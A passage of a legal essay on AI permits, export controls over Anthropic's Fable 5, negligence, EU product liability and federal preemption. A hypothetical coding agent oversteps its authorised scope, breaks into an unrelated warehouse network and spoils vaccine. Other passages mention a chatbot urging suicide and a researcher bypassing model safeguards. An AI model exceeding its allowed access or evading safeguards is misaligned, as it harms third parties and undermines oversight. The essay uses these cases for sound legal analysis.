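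In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) expands this reply into a broad case against regulating AI output. He starts with the reader's right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. He adds that a developer's choices of training data and guardrails resemble a newspaper editor's choices, which the First Amendment also protects.

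A useful case on permits is *Thomas v. Collins* (1945). Texas required union organizers to get a card from the state before recruiting members, and it punished a union president for speaking without one. State officials had no real discretion to refuse the card, but the Supreme Court still sided with the speaker, partly because workers had a right to hear him. An AI permit that officials could refuse would be a heavier burden than that card.

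Barthold argues mainly against proposals such as bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. His argument fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits Larkspur's coding agent, because breaking into a network doesn't communicate an idea to anyone. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI output is speech. Early in *Garcia*, the Florida judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech, and the case later settled.

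### Permits as prior restraints

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing unlawful speech afterward as ordinary laws do. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, and requiring a permit is an obvious way to impose one. Mark and Scher distinguish between classifying AI research as secret and requiring approval for AI models, two policies that courts would treat differently.

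Classifying research would forbid scientists to publish certain findings. The government could usually justify that only by proving that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met a similar test and stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. It would be harder to prove that a paper on AI training methods would lead to a catastrophe, because the damage a hydrogen bomb could do was already well known.

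Requiring approval for models would resemble the film censorship that the Supreme Court considered in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court allowed states to review films before release only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof, and was subject to prompt court review. Mark and Scher add a fourth requirement from other cases, that officials apply clear standards, and they think an AI approval program could meet all four.

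The burden of proof seems to be a bigger problem than they acknowledge. An ordinary permit program makes the applicant prove that its product is safe, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden on the government. If a court applied *Freedman* to Larkspur's agent, the regulator could not keep the agent off the market just because Larkspur had not proved it safe. A law would be easier to defend if it required the government to find an unacceptable danger by a fixed deadline before blocking a model. The Center for AI Policy's proposal to score applications under a holistic rubric would be especially vulnerable because it would leave so much to officials' judgment.

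These safeguards may not apply if the permit doesn't depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a city to require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*, because the rules applied equally to a protest and a picnic. A test of whether Larkspur's agent can break into a network might be neutral in this way, but a test of whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a pathogen depends on what the chatbot says. Mark and Scher expect a permit law to need both kinds of test.

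A rule based on content must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. Few rules pass, but regulators can find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A permit rule that restricts a model's help with biological weapons resembles that ban. Courts may find the danger of losing control of a model too abstract to justify a restriction. A permit condition about a chatbot's political opinions would almost certainly fail. Licenses for chips or data centers would raise the fewest speech problems, because hardware is not expression.

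### The June 2026 halt

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 left early government access to frontier models voluntary. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. Officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

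That approval did not last the week. Officials learned from Amazon that one of its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company said the researcher had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work.

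The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which export regulations let it send to tell one company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The department used one in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China and Russia. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

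It is doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer but never the weights or the code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

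The government had two possible replies. First, a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access would eventually give away the technology. Second, export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks this could include some of a model's answers, such as those that enable cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers. A general ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was in dispute.

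Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Export controls are hard to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions normally used to sue an agency. A plaintiff has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The lawsuit may therefore never produce a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

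### Is permission now required in practice?

For those 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its models to the public, in practice if not in law. But the requirement came after release, covered one company and had no published test for Anthropic to pass. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria would restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the notice procedure in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A permit statute would normally settle such questions in advance.

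The episode probably made voluntary review harder to refuse. On June 26, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. No law required the developer to agree, but it had just seen two competing models go offline within hours.

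Export law is still a poor substitute for a permit statute. A company that could reliably check nationality could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, however dangerous the model was. Export rules also generally exempt software published for anyone to use, so they are weakest against open-weight models. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the standards and procedure if the government is going to block and unblock frontier models.

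Instead, the administration has added more voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the FTC might be able to sue for deception, provided the promise mattered to consumers and was likely to mislead them.

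## Does holding a permit protect a company that is sued?

A permit usually helps the company but does not end the case. In most American courts, a company that followed every safety regulation can tell the jury so, but the jury can still find it negligent. If the company broke a safety rule, the breach alone can establish negligence. State courts developed these rules for railroads, drivers and manufacturers, and the rules would apply to AI permits unless a permit statute changed them.

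### Why compliance is not a complete defense

In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a railroad argued that it had taken the precautions the law required at a street crossing where an accident occurred. The Supreme Court replied that neither lawmakers nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what reasonable care would mean at every crossing, so the question was for the jury.

The modern version of this rule appears in the Restatements, which are summaries of state law that courts often follow. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes them. Under section 4 of its 1998 volume on products liability, a jury may consider compliance with a safety regulation when deciding whether a product is defective, but can still find that a compliant product is defective. Section 16 of its volume on physical and emotional harm has much the same rule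 for negligence.

Courts presume that regulators set minimum standards. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, tests that presumption by analyzing the regulator's decision with the Learned Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose officials considered making Larkspur's agent ask a person before it entered any unfamiliar network. Each year, the step would cost $10 million and reduce expected losses from catastrophes by $6 million. Officials concerned only with catastrophes would not require it. But it would also prevent $9 million a year in losses from ordinary break-ins, for a total benefit of $15 million. A jury could therefore find Larkspur careless for omitting the precaution, even though the regulator had declined to require it.

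If officials had counted both kinds of loss and put the total at $8 million, Geistfeld argues that the court should accept their decision and reject a claim that Larkspur should have taken the step. Larkspur would lose this defense if the facts behind the decision changed, for example if the cost of the step fell to $5 million, someone invented a cheaper alternative, or the agent turned out to pose a danger that officials had not known about. Larkspur would also have to prove that officials had considered all the relevant risks, because the defendant bears the burden of proving this defense.

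The products Restatement similarly lets a court treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the lawsuit, and came from a thorough, expert process. AI permits would often fail these tests. The July FRONTIER standard, for example, covers only catastrophic risk, so a jury would learn little about a smaller accident from a finding that Larkspur met it. Models also change within months, so a standard could soon be out of date. Geistfeld notes that a 2007 review found that even the FDA, whose drug rules are among the strictest for any product, lacked the scientific capacity to keep up with its duties. A new AI office would start with less experience and weaker tests.

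Section 16 gives a compliant company full protection in one situation, when a precaution would have required it to break a statute. A jury cannot find the company negligent for leaving that precaution out. A permit law that barred Larkspur from changing its agent without approval could therefore excuse it for not fixing a flaw while officials reviewed the fix. Larkspur might still be negligent if it kept selling the flawed version during the review.

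### When a breach proves negligence

The opposite rule is called negligence per se. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), a company is negligent if it violates, without an excuse, a statute designed to prevent the type of accident it caused and to protect people like the victim. The jury does not consider whether a careful company might have done the same. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the harm.

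The limit on the type of accident comes from an English case, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A statute required shipowners to build pens to stop disease from spreading among animals. A shipowner did not build them, and the plaintiff's animals washed overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the statute was meant to prevent disease. Similarly, a permit condition requiring Larkspur to encrypt its model weights is meant to prevent theft, so a breach of that condition would not help someone sue over harm from the agent's bad advice.

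Section 15 excuses a company from negligence per se if it took reasonable care to comply, if the rule was confusing, or if obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying. For example, Larkspur might be excused for violating a condition that required it to shut down the agent immediately after an incident if doing so would have cut off a hospital during an emergency.

The wording officials choose also affects liability. A New Mexico opinion on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, distinguishes a specific requirement, which creates an absolute duty, from a duty stated in general terms, which leaves the jury to decide what was reasonable. A requirement to "keep activity logs for one year" would support negligence per se, while "test adequately" would add little to an ordinary negligence claim.

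In some states, breaking an agency's rule also counts for less in court than breaking a statute. In New York and many other jurisdictions, violating a state statute can be negligence per se, while violating an agency's regulation is only evidence of negligence, according to Primerus, an association of law firms. A condition that officials write for a single permit holder is arguably even less like a statute than a regulation is. Congress or a state legislature could settle the question by declaring that breaking a permit condition violates the statute itself, and by saying whether an injured person may rely on the breach.

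### Operating without a permit

A company that operates without a permit breaks the law more plainly than one that violates a permit condition, but the missing permit often proves less in a lawsuit. In the leading case, *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical license. She won at trial after the judge told jurors that they could treat the lack of a license as some evidence of negligence. New York's highest court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. Judge Irving Lehman reasoned that the licensing law protected patients from unskilled practitioners and that a license would not have made the chiropractor more careful, so the patient had to show that he lacked skill or care and that this injured her.

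New York's legislature later changed this rule for medicine. The statute, as published by the New York State Senate, makes practicing without authorization prima facie evidence of negligence when the unauthorized treatment contributed to the injury. The patient can take the case to a jury on that evidence alone, though the defendant can still rebut it.

Lehman's reasoning survives elsewhere. In *Gretchen Bish v. Smith & Nephew Richards*, Judge W. Frank Crawford (2000) of a Tennessee appeals court considered claims that manufacturers had sold spinal implants without the FDA approval they needed. He followed a 1999 federal decision, *Talley v. Danek*, which held that a duty to get approval is an administrative requirement and not a standard of care. The court also upheld the trial judge's decision to keep the FDA's records from the jury, because a lack of approval did not by itself show that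 a device was defective and the records might confuse jurors. Bexis (2007), a defense lawyer who blogs about drug and device cases, argues that some statutes, including licensing laws, should never support negligence per se.

Courts have disagreed. Lexplug's summary of *Cabiroy v. Scipione*, a Pennsylvania decision, reports that the court let federal law on misbranded and adulterated devices set the standard of care in a suit against a doctor who had used an unapproved substance.

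Lehman's argument seems weaker for AI than for medicine. Jurors could hear how the chiropractor had treated his patient and compare his technique with accepted practice, whether or not he held a license. For an AI model, the permit tests may be the main evidence of how the model behaves, and a developer that never applied may never have run them. A permit statute could therefore follow New York's later approach and make the lack of a permit prima facie evidence of negligence, which the developer could rebut with its own tests.

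A careless company could also pay more in damages if it deliberately evaded the permit requirement. Lehman distinguished an earlier criminal case in which his court had allowed a missing license to be considered in deciding whether proven negligence was bad enough to punish. A jury considering punitive damages might reason the same way about a developer that knew it needed a permit and released its model without one.

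### Statutes that protect permit holders

Legislatures can make a permit a stronger defense than courts do. Colorado, for instance, presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with a government safety standard, and the plaintiff must rebut that presumption. Congress can go further by preempting state tort claims, and some AI proposals would offer approved developers protection from lawsuits.

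The best-known protection for permit holders, the Clean Water Act's "permit shield", only covers suits brought under that act. A factory that obeys its discharge permit counts as obeying the act's main pollution limits, so neither the government nor a citizens' group can sue it under the act by arguing that officials should have set stricter limits. In *Piney Run* (2001), a federal appeals court extended the shield to pollutants that a permit did not mention, if the holder had disclosed them and officials could reasonably have anticipated the discharge.

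The shield does not protect a factory from nuisance suits by its neighbors. In *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court let Vermont landowners sue a New York paper mill for nuisance under New York law. A similar AI statute would protect Larkspur from fines for a risk that it had disclosed, but the people it injured could still sue. Because the protection would depend on disclosure, Larkspur would also have a reason to show officials its worst test results.

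A permit shield gives a company little protection if the permit contains a catch-all duty. In *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make permit holders responsible for the quality of the water they discharge into, partly because a holder that followed every specific term might still face huge penalties. A condition that an AI agent must never contribute to serious harm would raise the same problem.

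Michigan also protected drug makers from lawsuits by injured people. Under a 1995 law, a drug was not defective if the FDA had approved it and the drug and its label matched the approval when the drug left the manufacturer. The law made an exception for a company that had bribed officials or misled the FDA, but in 2004 a federal appeals court held that plaintiffs could use the exception only if federal authorities had found the misconduct. The law kept most Michigan residents from recovering over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from people in other states.

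Michigan's legislature repealed the immunity in 2023. The immunity's main flaw was that it tied protection to what the FDA had known at the time of approval, even after doctors learned more. Geistfeld's version of the defense would no longer have applied once a new risk was discovered. The difference would matter even more for AI, since developers and users regularly discover abilities in a model months after its release.

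### Permit records as evidence

Someone who sues an AI developer today has to show what a careful developer would have done, usually through expert testimony. Under a permit program, specific permit conditions would help show this. The developer's application would show which risks it knew about, and its later reports would show when it learned of a failure. The plaintiff could normally use the developer's own statements against it, and courts often admit the factual findings of official investigations.

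An exemption from public-records requests, such as the one FRONTIER would give verifiers' reports, does not normally stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. To encourage candor, Congress has gone further for some reports and barred their use in suits for damages, including railroads' accident reports and the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on accidents. An AI permit law could protect incident reports in the same way and still let plaintiffs obtain the logs and test results behind them. Without any protection, companies will have lawyers write their reports, and officials will learn less from them.

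*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was common. It cites a 1932 case that a tugboat owner lost because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. On this argument, a plaintiff could cite the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, against a developer that ignored it.

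"Legal force" is a strong term for the effect of a voluntary standard, since a jury may disregard one but normally may not disregard a safety statute. The federal framework also describes how to organize risk management more than it prescribes precautions. In the tugboat case, the owner was held liable even though it had done what most of its competitors did. A developer that follows an industry standard gets some credit, but a jury can still decide the whole industry was careless.

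### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but thinks plaintiffs will struggle to prove carelessness. Developers have most of the expertise. Many independent testers used to work for them, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. An injured person may not find a qualified expert willing to testify.

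One proposal would let a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to. Product liability law already has a similar rule for products that fail in obvious ways, and negligence law lets juries infer carelessness from accidents that don't ordinarily happen without it. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation. A chatbot that urged a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

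A permit would make the second definition easier to apply, because the permit's conditions would record what the public could expect. It would also give the developer an argument in response, and jurors who heard that officials had tested the model might hesitate to infer carelessness from one failure.

Ramakrishnan would also make developers pay for more kinds of harm. Suppose a model repeatedly enters a stranger's online database without damaging it, and the owner spends heavily to understand the threat. A person who did this might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, but the owner has no remedy in tort law. Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a duty to take care not to release models that behave this way.

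Ramakrishnan does not think better tort rules would be enough. The prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for harm and disclosing it, and a developer facing a judgment that would bankrupt it might take even greater risks to earn enough to survive. A legislature could authorize extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate and disclose the harm it caused, or that had not hired independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan now concludes that outsiders need legal power to check developers before harm occurs, although he suggested in 2024 that direct regulation might be premature. A permit requirement could supply that power, and making developers test their systems before selling them would reduce the advantage of not knowing about harm.

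### One break-in, five ways

Suppose a hospital runs Larkspur's agent overnight to find weak points in its own network. The agent gets into the computers of a cold-storage warehouse that has no contract with the hospital or Larkspur and switches off the refrigeration. Vaccine worth $4 million spoils, and the warehouse spends $600,000 to investigate.

Whether Larkspur's permit protects it in a lawsuit depends on what went wrong. The permit requires Larkspur to encrypt its model weights. It also requires the agent to stay within the networks that a customer lists and to test only networks that the customer owns.

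| What happened | Larkspur, the developer | The hospital, the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone followed the permit | Exposed if a careful developer would have done more | Exposed if it set up or supervised the agent badly |
| An update switched off the network boundary | Most exposed, since the breach may prove negligence | Exposed only for its own carelessness |
| Larkspur did not encrypt its weights | As with full compliance | As with full compliance |
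| Larkspur never got a permit | Exposed if the warehouse proves carelessness, with no permit to cite | Exposed if it should have checked |
| The hospital aimed the agent at the warehouse | Exposed if it could foresee and prevent the misuse | Most exposed |

In the case of full compliance, suppose the hospital listed a server it shared with the warehouse, so the agent went through an address on the approved list. The warehouse would argue that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before using an unfamiliar password, and Larkspur would answer that officials had reviewed the boundary and found it adequate. If the officials had considered only catastrophes, their approval would be only evidence of care. The hospital would have to explain why it listed a shared server and left nobody watching. Ramakrishnan's doctrine might not help the warehouse much here, because a human tester who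 relied on the hospital's list would probably not have committed a crime.

The warehouse's case becomes much stronger if an update switched off the boundary. The condition was specific and meant to protect outsiders like the warehouse from break-ins. Larkspur could still argue that it took reasonable care to comply, that a permit condition is not a statute, or that the agent would have got in anyway. If officials had imposed the boundary only to protect customers' own data, the Restatement's rule would not cover the warehouse. Geistfeld would still count the breach, because the precaution was worth taking for the customers alone, and protecting the warehouse was a further benefit.

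Larkspur's failure to encrypt the weights is irrelevant because nobody stole them. Larkspur would ask the judge to keep that failure from the jury, and the judge would probably agree unless the warehouse sought punitive damages and could show that Larkspur had a pattern of ignoring permit conditions.

Without a permit, Larkspur would face fines and a court order to stop selling, but under *Brown v. Shyne* the warehouse would still have to prove that the agent was carelessly made. It could try to do so by running the tests required for a permit. If the agent failed them, the warehouse could argue that it had suffered the kind of harm the permit law was meant to prevent, which the patient in *Brown* had not shown. The hospital's liability would depend on whether a careful buyer would have checked for a permit. Under Higgins's approach, in which each operator needs a permit to run a system,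 the hospital might itself be operating unlawfully.

If the hospital deliberately pointed the agent at the warehouse, perhaps to see whether a supplier was secure, it would bear most of the blame. Larkspur's permit would not help the hospital and would not help Larkspur much either, since officials had approved a different use. Selling a product for an unapproved use does not automatically prove fault. One manufacturer in the Tennessee case had clearance for its screws only on the front and side of the spine, and the jury was still not allowed to hear the FDA's view of other uses. But Larkspur could well be found at fault if it knew that customers often entered networks they did not own and had done nothing to stop them.

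The spoiled vaccine matters to the claim in all five versions because it is property damage. If the agent had only looked around, most states would treat the $600,000 as a purely financial loss, and the warehouse might recover nothing even after a clear breach. A permit statute could fix this by letting victims recover the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in.

### European product liability

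The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the directive covers software however the company supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Products on the market by December 9, 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will apply for about a decade.

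The warehouse could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. But an employee could claim against Larkspur if the agent also erased the family photographs on her home computer. The directive covers personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell AI agents under their own brands are liable without fault for injuries but not for money that an agent loses.

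Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the harm she suffered. This resembles section 14 of the American Restatement, except that the company can rebut the presumption. The court also presumes a defect if the company fails to hand over evidence as ordered, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, a rule close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect may need to show only that one was likely.

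The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would be natural examples of mandatory safety requirements, but the EU has postponed them, so claimants will at first have fewer AI-specific rules to cite.

Complying with the rules gives a company little protection. Under Article 11, it escapes liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. If the law required Larkspur to keep its logs in a particular format, and that format exposed customers' passwords, Larkspur might have a defense. A CE mark or a certificate from an outside assessor would not give it one. If a later update under Larkspur's control caused the harm, it could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when sold. It may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although the directive lets countries limit that defense under strict conditions.

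The directive mainly targets companies in the supply chain. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it. Otherwise, the employee and the warehouse would have to sue it under national law and would usually have to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims. If a defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

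Some lawmakers want to revive the AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps they left with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, after incidents in which AI agents caused harm, including during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about reviving the rules. A Green member of the Parliament argued for liability by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

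Italy already has a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. An Italian warehouse might therefore have an easier case than the same business in a neighboring country.

Even the product rules may not start at the same time in every country. Germany is well advanced in writing the new directive into national law and Spain is at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland had published no draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government expected to meet the deadline. Because a directive does not by itself create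 duties between private parties, claimants in a country that is late will have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

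## When does federal approval bar lawsuits under state law?

Federal approval bars a lawsuit under state law if a federal statute says so, or if the plaintiff's claim conflicts with something federal officials have decided. Otherwise the suit goes ahead, and the approval is at most evidence that the company took care. This bar, called preemption, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, including the state tort law that governs most injury claims. Preemption is a much stronger defense than compliance with federal requirements, because a company that wins on it usually gets the claim dismissed before a jury hears the case.

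Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a clause that forbids states to make certain rules. It is implied when no such clause covers the claim, but a company cannot obey both state and federal law or the state rule would frustrate a federal purpose. Occasionally Congress regulates a field so completely that states cannot regulate it at all. Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which preserves some state law, and courts then have to decide how to read the two clauses together.

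### Medical devices

The 1976 federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose any safety "requirement" on a device that differs from, or adds to, a federal one. Two patients injured during treatment with Medtronic products sued the company. The Supreme Court let one suit proceed and barred the other because the FDA had allowed the two products onto the market by different routes.

The stricter route is premarket approval. The manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the FDA weighs the device's benefits against its risks. This review took about 1,200 hours per application when the Court looked at the process. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement to make any change to the design, manufacturing or label that affects safety. Most devices that the FDA reviews take a shorter route called clearance, in which the manufacturer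 shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed three years after it was implanted. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed even though the FDA had cleared the device, because the FDA had checked whether it resembled an older device and had not required a particular design. These reviews took an average of 20 hours. The FDA's general rules on manufacturing and labeling didn't bar her claims either, because they covered almost every device and weren't specific to hers.

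In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that premarket approval barred Charles Riegel's claims over a balloon catheter that burst while a surgeon was opening his artery. The FDA had fixed the catheter's design and label, which imposed requirements on that particular device. The Court also held that a "requirement" includes a duty enforced through a tort suit, because a verdict that a catheter should have been safer in effect requires the manufacturer to change it, just as a regulation does.

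Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion defended this result on policy grounds. He argued that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA considers both. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after a series of dangerous devices and had given no sign that it meant to take away their remedies. In 2009, within a year of the decision, a federal judge in Minnesota relied on *Riegel* to dismiss patients' consolidated claims over the Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire for implanted defibrillators that Medtronic had withdrawn because it could fracture.

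Patients with an approved device can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. Patients can't sue the manufacturer for lying to the FDA, because the Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that punishing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's job. An AI permit law that relied on applicants' honesty would therefore need to state whether a victim could sue over a false application.

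### Drug labels

Congress never wrote a similar clause for prescription drugs. Diana Levine, the plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), had her forearm amputated after a Vermont clinic injected her with Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan and the drug reached an artery. A jury found that the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label barred the suit, but the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, six to three.

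FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterward, so it could have obeyed both the agency and the jury. Clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning would have given Wyeth a defense. The Court also reasoned that the FDA could not closely monitor 11,000 drugs by itself, and that lawsuits reveal hidden dangers.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs. Federal law required them to copy the brand-name label, so they could not add a warning on their own. The Court ruled that the claims were barred even though the makers could have asked the FDA for help with changing it. The same inadequate warning could therefore make a brand-name maker liable but not a generic maker.

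### Cars

Federal rules can also bar a suit when they deliberately leave a choice to companies. Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda without an airbag when she hit a tree. Federal standards at the time required automatic protection in only some new cars and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court ruled, five to four, that a jury could not hold Honda liable for its choice. The Transportation Department had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of devices gradually, so that they could solve technical problems and the public would come to accept the devices.

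Under a savings clause in the auto safety statute, complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court concluded from this that the statute's express preemption clause did not cover tort suits. It also held that implied preemption could still bar them.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a minivan passenger who died wearing only a lap belt. Federal rules allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in her seat. The Court let her family's suit proceed because the Department of Transportation had allowed the choice mainly because of cost and was not trying to encourage a variety of belts. A company that relies on *Geier* therefore needs to show both that regulators allowed a choice and why they did.

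### A licensed nuclear plant

*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) tested how far state tort law applies in a field regulated almost entirely by the federal government. Karen Silkwood worked at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated in 1974. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that punishing it for its safety practices amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety, which the Supreme Court had barred the year before.

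The Court nevertheless held, five to four, that federal law did not bar the punitive award. Congress had assumed that victims would sue under state law when it created a compensation system for nuclear accidents, and it was possible for the company to pay both federal fines and state punitive damages. The case is the best precedent against the idea that strict licensing alone protects a company from state lawsuits. However, the decision depends on the history of one statute, so Congress could not count on courts to reach the same result for AI.

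### Which claims would survive AI approval?

Suppose the owner of the warehouse whose vaccine spoiled sues Larkspur, arguing that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before using an unfamiliar password.

**Approval by government testers.** Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, officials would decide whether to approve the model itself, much as the FDA does with a device. Their approval would not stop the suit unless Congress added a clause like the one in *Riegel*. Otherwise, the court would ask whether Larkspur could have added the safeguard without permission. If it could, *Wyeth* favors the warehouse. If the permit barred changes to the agent's design without approval, Larkspur could cite *Mensing* and might win even if it had never asked to make the change. Congress could prevent this by letting permit holders add safeguards first and seek approval afterward, as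 drug makers may do with warnings.

If Congress included a device-style clause, whether it barred a claim would depend largely on the depth of the review. A study of the agent's design that ended in binding conditions would resemble premarket approval. A quick check that an update closely resembled the previous version would resemble clearance, and the claim would probably survive as it did in *Lohr*. Since developers update their models constantly, many of the versions people use could get only the quick check. The American AI Security Act would let a developer release a model if officials missed their deadline, and in that case there would be no federal decision for the claim to conflict with.

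Informal federal approval is even less likely to bar state-law claims, because preemption generally requires a statute or an agency action with the force of law. Officials tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and approved its release in June 2026, but the program was voluntary, so a customer harmed by Fable 5 could still sue.

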